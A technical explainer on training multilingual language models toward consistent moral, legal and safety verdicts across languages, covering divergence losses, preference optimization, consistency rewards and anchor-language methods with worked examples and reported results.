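# Training language models to give the same moral and legal verdicts in every language

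## Verdicts that change with the language, and how a model is trained on agreement

Multilingual language models often answer the same question differently in different languages. Researchers have developed training methods that penalize this divergence or reward matching answers. Most published experiments with these methods use factual, mathematical, safety or cultural questions, so applying their results to moral and legal verdicts requires some inference.

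Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral questions to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In one item, a person explains that they stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer had overworked herself and was taking a break, and the model must decide whether the explanation is reasonable. One model accepted it in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the explanation, reasoning that there was no point in carrying on with a trainer who could no longer train effectively. In Hindi, the researchers' software could not find a verdict in its output. The model's reasons differed even where its verdicts matched. In English it cited the trainer's overwork as a fair and relevant factor, while in Russian it treated the break as a possible sign that the trainer was inefficient.

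The facts are the same in Arabic and in Spanish, so a person who speaks both could get either verdict by choosing a language. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, say that inconsistency should be fixed because it undermines users' trust and can lower accuracy, especially in low-resource languages (those with little text in the model's training data). The language of a prompt is also an unreliable sign of who is asking. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, describe a user whom the system has identified as British. The model answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, which they class as a failure to follow instructions.

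A *normative task* requires a judgment of what is right, permitted or lawful, often with no agreed answer key. The *verdict* is the model's final answer, reduced to a category such as "wrong" or "not wrong". To get a verdict, Farid and colleagues told the model to reason step by step in the language of the prompt and then return a number, usually 1 or 0, which a program extracted. *Parallel prompts* are the same question written in several languages. *Cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to parallel prompts, whether or not the answer is right.

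Prompts in different languages are equivalent only if the translation is accurate. Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare several translation systems before choosing one, but they caution that a translation can preserve the literal meaning and still change assumptions and connotations. Changing the prompt's language usually also changes the language the model reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by pairing, for instance, an English dilemma with an instruction to reason in Chinese. Across 13 models, the language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much variance in the verdicts as the language of the dilemma.

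### Consistency is not accuracy

Resck and colleagues describe a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but never misses the same question in both. Its accuracy looks stable, yet it is right in both languages on only 20% of the questions, and its answers conflict on the other 80%. Conversely, a model that gives the same false answer in both languages to every question has zero accuracy and full consistency. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) likewise notes that a consistent model can still get many multiple-choice questions wrong.

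A model with high accuracy in two languages must also be fairly consistent between them. If it is right 95% of the time in both, its answers must match on at least 90% of questions. A developer working on arithmetic can therefore hope to improve consistency by improving accuracy. This is often not possible for a normative task, where the only answer key may be the majority opinion of some group of annotators, or there may be no key at all. Consistency can still be measured in both situations, which makes it attractive to train on, but measuring it won't reveal when the model makes the same error in both languages.

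### How far apart two answers are

In an invented example, a model answers the same moral question in three languages. It gives the verdict "wrong" with probability 0.9 in English, 0.6 in Spanish and 0.2 in Hindi, and "not wrong" otherwise.

Researchers can estimate such numbers by sampling many answers and counting verdicts, or read them from the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers. Raw probabilities of whole sentences are a bad basis for comparing languages, because they also depend on wording and on how the software splits text into units. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model assigns a probability of 0.90 to completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and a full stop, but only 0.13 to the equivalent completion in German. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model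 is less certain of the fact in German. Reducing answers to verdicts, and making the verdict probabilities add up to one in each language, removes much of this problem.

The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio of each possible verdict $y$'s two probabilities, using the weights of the first distribution. The result is zero only when the distributions are identical. With English first and Hindi second, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or 1.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With Hindi first, it is 1.36 nats.

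The order matters because the divergence weights each verdict by its probability in the first distribution. A verdict adds a lot to the divergence if it is common in the first distribution and rare in the second, but adds little if it is rare in the first, whatever its probability in the second. Suppose the Hindi probability of "wrong" fell from 0.2 to 0.01. The divergence with English first would rise to 3.82 nats, because Hindi would almost never give the usual English verdict. With Hindi first, it would rise to only 2.22 nats. If training has a single fixed target and no other term, both orders lead to the same end point, where the distributions match. They lead to different compromises when a model must satisfy several languages at once, or a target and some other constraint.

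The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The average of the English and Hindi distributions gives "wrong" a probability of 0.55, and the divergence between the two is 0.28 nats. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, so one extreme disagreement cannot dominate a training batch.

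| Pair (first, second) | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Spanish, Hindi | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| English, Hindi | 1.15 | 1.36 | 0.28 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between English and Spanish is similar to that between Spanish and Hindi, even though only the first pair shares a most likely verdict. The divergence reflects differences in confidence as well as in the verdict, and a user who sees only the verdict would not notice the differences in confidence.

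An *agreement loss* is a training term that grows as the model's answer distributions on parallel prompts move apart. Any of these divergences can serve as one. A model that gives the same answer to every question has perfect agreement, so an agreement loss needs a second term.

### Training on pairs and on rewards

Many cross-lingual methods work without computing a divergence between languages. They use *preference optimization*: training on pairs of answers so that the chosen one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The common form is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for training on human preferences. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

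$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability, relative to where it started, faster than the rejected one does. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

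In the original setting, people choose the better answer. Cross-lingual methods can use the same formula but base the choice on the model's own answers in other languages. For the Hindi prompt in the invented case, the chosen verdict might be "wrong" and the rejected one "not wrong". Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raised the Hindi probability of "wrong" from 0.2 to 0.5, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss would drop to 0.63. The loss would keep dropping as that probability rose past 0.9. A preference pair shows which verdict should become more likely but not by how much, so English confidence of 0.9 or 0.55 would produce the same pair.

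Reinforcement learning replaces the pair with a score. The model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more frequent. A *consistency reward* is higher when an answer matches the answers given in other languages. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used one on school mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers per problem in each language. The reward for an answer $y$ is

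$$r(y)=\log q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the answer's share of some target set of answers, for example those the same model gave in English.

With English as the target in the invented case, each Hindi sample of "wrong" gets a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, and each "not wrong" gets log 0.1, or −2.30. The Hindi average starts at −1.86. It would rise to −0.33 if Hindi matched English exactly, and to −0.11 if the model always answered "wrong" in Hindi. The reward alone therefore favours certainty over matching the English 0.9. This does no harm in arithmetic if the most likely answer is correct, but on a moral question that divides people, the lost 0.1 may have accurately reflected the disagreement.

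The standard brake is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

that is, the average reward of the model's answers minus $\beta$ times their divergence from the reference model's answers. Their reasons for the penalty are that a learned reward is accurate only near the answers on which developers fitted it, and that without a brake the model loses diversity and can collapse onto single high-reward answers. The penalty can also serve as the second term that an agreement loss needs: a model that switched to "wrong" on every question would pay heavily wherever the reference model had been confident of "not wrong".

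The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. For the Hindi prompt, with the English answers held fixed as the target, this gives "wrong" a probability of 0.24 when $\beta$ is 10, 0.69 when $\beta$ is 1, and practically 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. So $\beta$, which engineers usually treat as a technical setting, determines how much of the Hindi verdict remains. Published values of $\beta$ in mathematics are small. Elhady and colleagues set the weight of the penalty to 0.001, and *Align to the Pivot* (2026), another method that rewards agreement with English, uses 0.01. DPO optimizes the same objective in a different form, which is why the reference model and $\beta$ appear in its loss too.

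### Scoring agreement

The simplest score, *pairwise agreement*, is the share of questions on which two languages get the same verdict, averaged over all pairs of languages. Farid and colleagues instead report the share on which the verdicts differ, which was 0.18 between English and Spanish on their English-origin questions. In the invented case, if the model gives its most likely verdict in each language, one of the three pairs agrees.

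*RankC* compares the whole ranking of candidate answers. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) introduced it to measure consistency independently of accuracy, on factual questions with many candidates. For $M$ candidates, sorted by probability in each language, the score for one question is

$$\mathrm{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{M-k}}$$

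where $P@j$ is the fraction of the top $j$ candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights shrink quickly, so agreement near the top of the list counts most. Liu and colleagues define consistency as a divergence but report RankC, because the divergence would require a sum over every response the model could possibly generate.

RankC loses most of its advantage on a two-way verdict. With only two candidates, the top two always coincide, so the score is 1 if the languages share a first choice and 0.27 if they do not. English at 0.9 and Spanish at 0.6 still score 1. The three pairs in the invented case average 0.51, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement about half the time, although two of the three pairs disagree. RankC figures from factual benchmarks with four, five or ten candidates cannot be read directly as rates of matching moral verdicts.

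*Fleiss's kappa*, borrowed from studies of human annotators, treats each language as a rater and corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed pairwise agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if every language drew its verdicts at random from the overall mix, which is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. The correction can be large. Suppose a model judges ten questions in three languages, answers "wrong" in all three on eight of them, and answers "not wrong" in only one language on the other two. Pairwise agreement is 87%, but "wrong" makes up 28 of the 30 verdicts, so chance agreement is 88% and kappa is −0.07. If instead four questions get a unanimous "wrong", four get a unanimous "not wrong", and the other two split two to one in opposite directions, pairwise agreement is still 87% but kappa is 0.73.

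This is why Resck and colleagues prefer kappa to exact matching. A model that always picks the same option scores 100% on exact matching, but its kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), so they set it to 0. Their variant of kappa also counts unreadable answers, like the Hindi one in the trainer case, as disagreements. Like pairwise agreement, kappa doesn't measure confidence, so it would stay the same if the Spanish probability changed from 0.6 to 0.9.

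### What to pull the languages toward

Training with a divergence, a preference pair or a reward requires something to compare each answer with. The developer can choose an *anchor language*, usually English, whose answers are the target for all the others. Hindi and Spanish would then move toward 0.9 while English stayed the same. Alternatively, training can move the languages toward each other, so the English verdict can change too. The developer can also combine the answers in all languages into a *consensus answer*, by voting or averaging, and train every language toward it. Qi and colleagues sort existing methods similarly and class only the English-anchored ones as asymmetric.

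Some researchers hold that agreement should be enforced only on some questions. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, which would typically get a yes in English and a no in Japanese, for good reason. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, extends this to bribery and tax evasion, arguing that the right verdict can depend on whether the institutions behind the rule work. Liu and colleagues, whose method trains for consistency, warn that enforcing it too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures. A developer who accepts this has to decide which questions should have one answer everywhere before choosing a target for them.

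## Pulling every language toward an anchor language

Developers usually train and test a language model most thoroughly in one language, most often English. Using that language as an anchor extends the benefit to people who use other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *MPO*, which applies it to safety training, where a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The makers of the three models they trained treat languages such as Korean, Bengali and Swahili as out of scope, and tell anyone who deploys the models in those languages to do further safety work. Good data for that work is scarce. Machine translation of English data introduces odd phrasing and errors, especially in low-resource languages, and common preference methods are sensitive to such noise, so the model's own behaviour in English gives a cleaner signal.

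Zhao and colleagues also argue that safety guidelines are "universal principles" that users in every linguistic and cultural region must follow, citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. If a rule applies to everyone, a model that follows it in English but breaks it in Swahili is just making a mistake in Swahili. They don't extend this argument to values in general. They say they don't aim to impose one culture's ethical standards on others, and they leave aligning models with different cultures' values to future work.

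The argument for an anchor language fits some normative tasks better than others. A legal assistant that advises on one country's law should tell a tenant the same thing in any language, because the statute is the same. It is less obvious that the model's English answer should settle whether an overworked trainer is a good reason to stop exercising. Even where one answer should hold for everyone, an English anchor helps only if the model answers that kind of question better in English, which has to be tested separately.

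### The one-way loss

The simplest anchor method takes the model's English verdict distribution, freezes it, and minimizes the KL divergence from it to each other language:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{\ell\neq\text{en}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_{\text{en}}\,\|\,p_\ell\big)$$

The bar marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. Each term splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_{\text{en}}\,\|\,p_\ell\big)=-\sum_y \bar p_{\text{en}}(y)\log p_\ell(y)\;-\;H(\bar p_{\text{en}})$$

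The last part, the entropy of the English distribution, doesn't depend on the other language, so it can be dropped from the loss. The rest is the ordinary loss for supervised training on English verdicts. In the invented example, where the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Hindi, this amounts to training the model on Hindi examples where nine out of ten labels are "wrong" and one is "not wrong".

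A model with two possible verdicts in effect adjusts the log-odds $z_\ell=\log\frac{p_\ell}{1-p_\ell}$, where $p_\ell$ now stands for the probability of "wrong". The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}}{\partial z_\ell}=p_\ell-\bar p_{\text{en}}$$

The slope is −0.3 for Spanish and −0.7 for Hindi. Training moves against the slope, so both probabilities rise until they reach 0.9, with Hindi's log-odds rising faster at first. The total loss falls from 1.37 nats to zero.

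Freezing the English distribution requires an instruction to the training software, known as stopping the gradient: it must not calculate how a change in the English answer would affect the loss. Without that instruction, training can also shrink the divergence by moving English. The slope for the English log-odds would be

$$p_{\text{en}}(1-p_{\text{en}})\sum_{\ell\neq\text{en}}(z_{\text{en}}-z_\ell)$$

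which starts at 0.48, so the English probability would fall while the other two rose. If the three log-odds could move independently in small steps, the languages would meet at about 0.65. The formula still has English in the first position, but English no longer works as an anchor.

In a real network, the languages share most of their weights, so an update meant for Hindi can change the English answers even when no gradient passes through the English target. Taking the target from a frozen copy of the starting model keeps the target fixed, but the English answers of the model in training can still drift away from it. Some methods add a separate loss term to limit this drift.

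### The same model as teacher and student

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, applied a one-way divergence to whole responses. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output distribution. In their method, Multilingual Self-Distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. The student receives a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher receives the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. One of them writes a response. At every token (the unit of text that a model produces in one step), the software compares the two distributions over what comes next:

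$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\tilde w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,x^{*},C,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the Bengali request, $x^{*}$ the English one, $C$ the instruction, $y_{<t}$ the response so far and $L$ its length. The student's distribution comes first, the reverse of the order in the one-way loss above, so the loss penalises the student most for favouring tokens that the teacher would almost never write. Training updates only the student's weights. The method needs translated requests but no model responses written in advance, whereas Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating responses for the preference methods they compared at $1,200.

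The weights $\tilde w_t$ concentrate training on the tokens that decide whether the response is a refusal. Before rescaling, each weight is

$$w_t=\Big(1-\frac{H_t}{\log K}\Big)\big(1-p_S(y_t^{*})\big)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability among them, and $y_t^{*}$ is the teacher's first choice. The weight is high when the teacher is sure of a token and the student is unlikely to produce it. Qin and colleagues set $K$ to 32 and checked the weights against labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, tokens that bore on the safety decision had an average weight of 0.189, against 0.112 for the rest.

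If the verdict in the invented case were a single token, Hindi would get a weight of 0.72 and Spanish 0.36. Lowering the probability of the English verdict to 0.55 would only reduce the Hindi weight to 0.64, because a split between two tokens is narrow compared with an even spread over 32. So the weighting wouldn't exempt moral questions on which the English verdict is almost evenly split, though the target in this example would be a probability of 0.55 rather than certainty.

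Qin and colleagues trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those languages and six others. Their main test, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in each language. A response fails if it is unsafe, makes no sense or doesn't address the request. They compared their method with eleven others, including supervised training, several kinds of preference optimization, and MPO. The figures below for their method are from the version in which the student writes the responses.

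| Model | Failures before training (%) | Best other method (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

This training preserved general ability. LLaMA-3-8B, one of Meta's open models, scored 48.2% on a multilingual exam benchmark both before and after it, while supervised training on safe answers cut its score to 17.7%.

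The method did badly in Swahili on the Qwen models. When the teacher wrote the responses, Qwen-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Unusable text made up 57.1% of responses, and 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write the answer in Swahili, so the method also requires a model to know the target language well enough to express the judgment.

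On LLaMA-3-8B, the failure rate was 7.0% when the teacher had only the English request, 8.0% when it had only the instruction to reason in English, and 2.0% when it had both. For moral dilemmas, the instruction alone could change verdicts substantially, given how strongly the language of reasoning affected them in the experiments by Li and colleagues. A student that copied this teacher would learn to reason about morality in English as well as to match English verdicts.

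Qin and colleagues also tested a moving anchor by shifting the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way toward the student's after each step. With no shift, Qwen-3-8B failed on 10.0% of MultiJail requests. The failure rate was 12.0% with a shift of 1%, 14.7% with 2%, and 35.5% with 5%, far worse than the untrained model. On a second safety test, the two smaller shifts helped slightly, but the largest again did serious damage. This method differs from letting the gradient reach the anchor because the teacher moves only after the student has been updated, but in both cases the target changes in response to the languages it is supposed to correct.

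### Matching the gap between two answers

MPO, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, compares one number per question instead of whole distributions. It starts from two answers to the same request, a safe one $y_w$ and an unsafe one $y_l$, and measures how strongly the model prefers the safe one in language $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{RG}^{\ell}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

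The log-probability of each answer must be divided by its number of tokens because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a longer text has a lower probability whatever its content. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the refusal's and the unsafe answer's length-adjusted log-probabilities the reward gap. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.04 in Bengali, and the model failed on 9%, 22% and 55% of a sample of 100 harmful requests in those languages.

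Training pulls each language's gap toward the English one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^{\ell}-\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big)^2+\big\lVert h^{\text{en}}-h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from the frozen reference model. In the first term, the difference in brackets sets the size and direction of each update. While the Bengali gap is too small, training makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. If the gap becomes too large, the update reverses, whereas DPO would keep widening it. The second term keeps $h^{\text{en}}$, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, close to its original value, which guards against the drift that shared weights can cause.

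In the invented case, with each verdict a single token, the English gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the Hindi gap is −1.39. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss reaches zero when the Hindi odds are also nine to one, so the Hindi probability ends at 0.9, as it does under the one-way KL loss. With $\beta$ at 2, it would end at 0.75. Swapping the two verdicts doesn't change the loss, so MPO needs two contrasting answers to a moral question but no label for which is right. If the model preferred the worse answer in English, the loss would train it to prefer that answer by the same margin in the other languages.

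Zhao and colleagues took 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers in English and translated them into six languages with Google Translate. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared MPO with supervised training and eight preference methods. On MultiJail, across English and five other languages, MPO cut LLaMA-3.1's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while the best alternative cut it to 11.5%. Gemma-2's average fell from 11.0% to 6.8% with MPO and to 8.8% with the best alternative. After MPO, Gemma-2 still failed on 16.5% of requests in Bengali, and its failure rate in Arabic fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%. LLaMA-3.1's mathematics scores in the other languages rose, while its scores on a knowledge test fell by less than a point.

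Zhao and colleagues tried two variants of their method on LLaMA-3.1. In one, they replaced the English gap for each question with its average over all questions, 1.58, and got only limited gains. Much of the useful signal is evidently in how the English model's preference varies from question to question. In the other, they replaced the term that preserves English representations with a KL penalty, and the average failure rate rose to 42.1%, worse than before any training. They explain that the penalty was too strong and kept the gaps from changing. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL penalty, the usual way to limit drift, will still allow the transfer from English.

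### Preference pairs built around an English answer

Other methods keep the standard DPO loss and use the anchor to decide which answers to prefer. She, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for school mathematics in *MAPO*. For each problem, their model writes several solutions in, say, Chinese and one in English. A separate translation model then calculates how probable the English solution is as a translation of each Chinese one. Of any two Chinese solutions, the one with the higher translation probability becomes the preferred answer. They ran three rounds of this, sampling new solutions from the updated model each time. They also tried reinforcement learning with the translation probability as the reward.

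In one problem, 182 students ask for mashed potatoes on the menu and 166 more than that ask for bacon. The untrained model added the numbers in English and got 348, but subtracted them in Chinese and got 16. After training, its Chinese solution followed the English one line by line.

She and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 13 billion parameters and tested them in ten languages. On MSVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average accuracy of MathOctopus 7B rose from 41.2% to 57.4%. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct solutions raised it to 48.7%. On MGSM, a harder set of 250 problems per language, average accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and it fell in French from 43.2% to 40.8% and in English from 52.0% to 45.6%. The preference data contained no English prompts, so the English loss must have come through the shared weights. The loss may not be specific to training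 toward an anchor, since fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered English accuracy even further, to 43.2%.

The paper measures consistency as the share of questions answered correctly in another language that the model also answers correctly in English. This share rose in every language, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes the same mistake in two languages.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, found two faults in this approach. It accepts any English answer as a reference, even a bad one, and translation probability is a poor measure of the quality of mathematics, code or open-ended writing. When they reproduced MAPO, only 7% to 17% of its mathematics pairs, depending on the model, had a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one.

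CM-Align samples 30 answers to each question in every language. For mathematics, it chooses the English reference by majority vote on the final number. For code and general instructions, it chooses the English answer most similar to all the others. In each other language, the answer closest to that reference becomes the chosen answer and the most distant becomes the rejected one. The method drops questions that offer no contrast, such as those where every sample gives the same number. It then trains the model with DPO, adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

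Zhang and colleagues used CM-Align to train three models on English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. With no answer key, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on MGSM in ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1%, compared with 60.2% for MAPO. CM-Align beat MAPO by about one point on Llama-3-8B and by less on Qwen2.5-3B. Gains in code were larger, with Llama-3.2-3B's success rate rising from 29.4% to 47.4%. But Llama-3-8B lost about a point on MGSM in both English and Russian, and MAPO did better than CM-Align on that model in Bengali. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 8% in Swahili, up from 3.2%.

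The choice of similarity measure mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues compared mathematics answers by text similarity instead of by final number, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell to 57.8%, below where it began. Text similarity could also mislead on moral questions, because two essays that reach opposite verdicts on the same dilemma may share most of their content and could easily be scored as a match. A program can instead vote on extracted verdicts as easily as on numbers.

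### Rewarding a match with English

*Align to the Pivot* uses reinforcement learning, again on school mathematics. It first fine-tunes the model to translate each question into English before answering in the original language. In the second stage, the model does this for a Swahili question, for example, then separately answers its own English translation. The Swahili answer gets a reward of 1 if the two final numbers match, 0.1 if they don't, and 0 if the output has the wrong format.

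The experiments covered three models and ten languages. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM, including results for a version of the second stage that rewarded correct answers instead of matching ones.

| Model | Untrained (%) | First stage only (%) | Reward for matching English (%) | Reward for correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
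| DeepSeekMath-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used worked solutions that a program had checked for correctness. The agreement reward added between two and six points. It did about as well as a reward based on the answer key, a striking result for anyone who hopes to train without one. On MSVAMP, however, Llama-3-8B fell from 70.4% to 69.3% in Chinese and from 73.1% to 71.0% in Russian. The Chinese loss came from the first stage, and the agreement reward recovered part of it.

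On the invented moral question, a Hindi answer of "wrong" would earn an average reward of 0.91, and "not wrong" would earn 0.19. This reward, like the one Elhady and colleagues used, is therefore higher for certainty than for matching the English 0.9.

The model's reliance on its own translations is another weak point. When the trained Llama-3-8B received the original English question instead of its own translation, its accuracy on MGSM rose from 66.9% to 75.4%, so the translations were evidently losing information. A lost detail usually produces a wrong number in arithmetic, but if the translation of a moral dilemma left out the fact that someone had consented, the model would give two matching verdicts on a different dilemma and still be rewarded.

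A reward for resembling English can also change the language of the reply. *LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions in five languages. It scored each non-English answer by how closely its representation in the network's middle layers matched those of the model's English answers. Sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar representations in these layers. But the easiest way to resemble an English answer is to write in English, and after two rounds the share of replies in the language of the prompt had fallen from 80.6% to 20.5%, and in Spanish to under 1%. Adding a second factor to the reward, which favoured answers whose final-layer representation was typical of the target language, raised the average share to 90.8%. Tran and colleagues add that matching internal representations may miss meanings that depend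 on a culture or a context.

### When the anchor is wrong

One objection to using an anchor language is that its mistakes spread to every other language. Zhao and colleagues in effect tested this by running MPO on LLaMA-3.1 with weaker languages as the anchor. With Arabic, the second-safest language they used, the average failure rate fell from 31.9% to 17.0%, a much smaller drop than with English. The average rose to 44.5% with Swahili and 58.2% with Bengali. Using Bengali also raised the failure rate in English from 14.6% to 35.6%.

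English is not always the best anchor. Zhao and colleagues got safer results with Chinese as the anchor on Qwen2.5, whose main languages are Chinese and English, but Qin and colleagues found English slightly better on Qwen-3-8B. Both groups could compare anchors by counting failures. A developer choosing an anchor for contested moral questions has no such count and must decide on other grounds which language's verdicts to copy.

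CM-Align partly answers the objection, because it filters the anchor language's answers before using them as references for training in other languages. For Llama-3.2-3B, a randomly picked English answer to a mathematics problem was correct 81.0% of the time, and the majority answer 90.8% of the time. Using majority answers instead of random ones as references raised average accuracy on MGSM from 62.0% to 65.1%, most of the gain from picking references with an answer key (65.8%).

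Voting works because a model that makes arithmetic mistakes tends to make different ones each time, so the right answer gets the most votes. The same variation keeps the reward in *Align to the Pivot* from reinforcing most English mistakes. The answer in another language matched the English one in 82% to 98% of cases when the English answer was right, but in only 12% to 35% when it was wrong.

When a moral question has only two possible verdicts, any two wrong verdicts are the same, so a model can agree with itself across languages and still be wrong. Suppose that there is a right answer, and that the model gives it 60% of the time in each of two languages, independently. The languages will agree on 52% of questions, and on nearly a third of those both will be wrong. If wrong answers never coincided, every agreement would be correct. Arithmetic comes closer to this because two wrong numbers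 can differ.

Filtering by self-consistency removes answers that are unusual for the model, so it leaves consistent biases in place. If the English model calls an act wrong nine times in ten because its training text reflects one country's customs, a vote over 30 samples will return "wrong" almost every time, and the filter will rate that answer as an excellent reference. In the 9% of mathematics references that CM-Align still got wrong, the most common English answer was a mistake. Those mistakes could be found with an answer key, which contested moral questions don't have.

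The filter also treats genuine uncertainty as noise. If the probability of answering "wrong" in English is 0.55, a vote over 30 samples would pick "wrong" as the reference 71% of the time and "not wrong" the other 29%. DPO would then train each language firmly toward the winning verdict, even though the English answers were almost evenly split.

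## Pulling languages toward each other

Training other languages to match English can erase knowledge that the model has only in those languages, such as a fact about Korea that it learned from Korean text. Training languages toward each other lets corrections pass in both directions. Liu and colleagues expect equal treatment to work best when two languages are of comparable quality, or when policy requires reciprocity. European Union legislation, for example, is equally authentic in every official language, so a legal assistant has no master version to copy.

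Training can treat languages equally without moving their answers to the midpoint. Suppose the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 in English and 0.5 in another language. If the 0.5 is just a guess, it should move most of the way to 0.9, and the 0.9 should hardly move. Some agreement losses move the less confident answer further in this way, but the best-known one doesn't.

### Adding the divergence in both directions

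Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, trained an earlier kind of multilingual model, one that classifies text but doesn't write it. Their method, xTune, compares the model's predictions $P$ on an example with its predictions $Q$ on an altered copy, such as a translation, and penalizes the divergence in both directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}_S(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar P\,\|\,Q\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar Q\,\|\,P\big)$$

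The bar again marks a constant, so each term is a one-way loss, and each language is the anchor in one term. In the invented example, where the probability of "wrong" is 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Hindi, the slopes for their log-odds are 0.7 and −0.7. If the two could move independently in small steps, they would move equal distances in log-odds and meet at a probability of 0.6. A language at 0.5 would meet English at 0.75, so this loss does bring the two languages to a midpoint, at least in log-odds.

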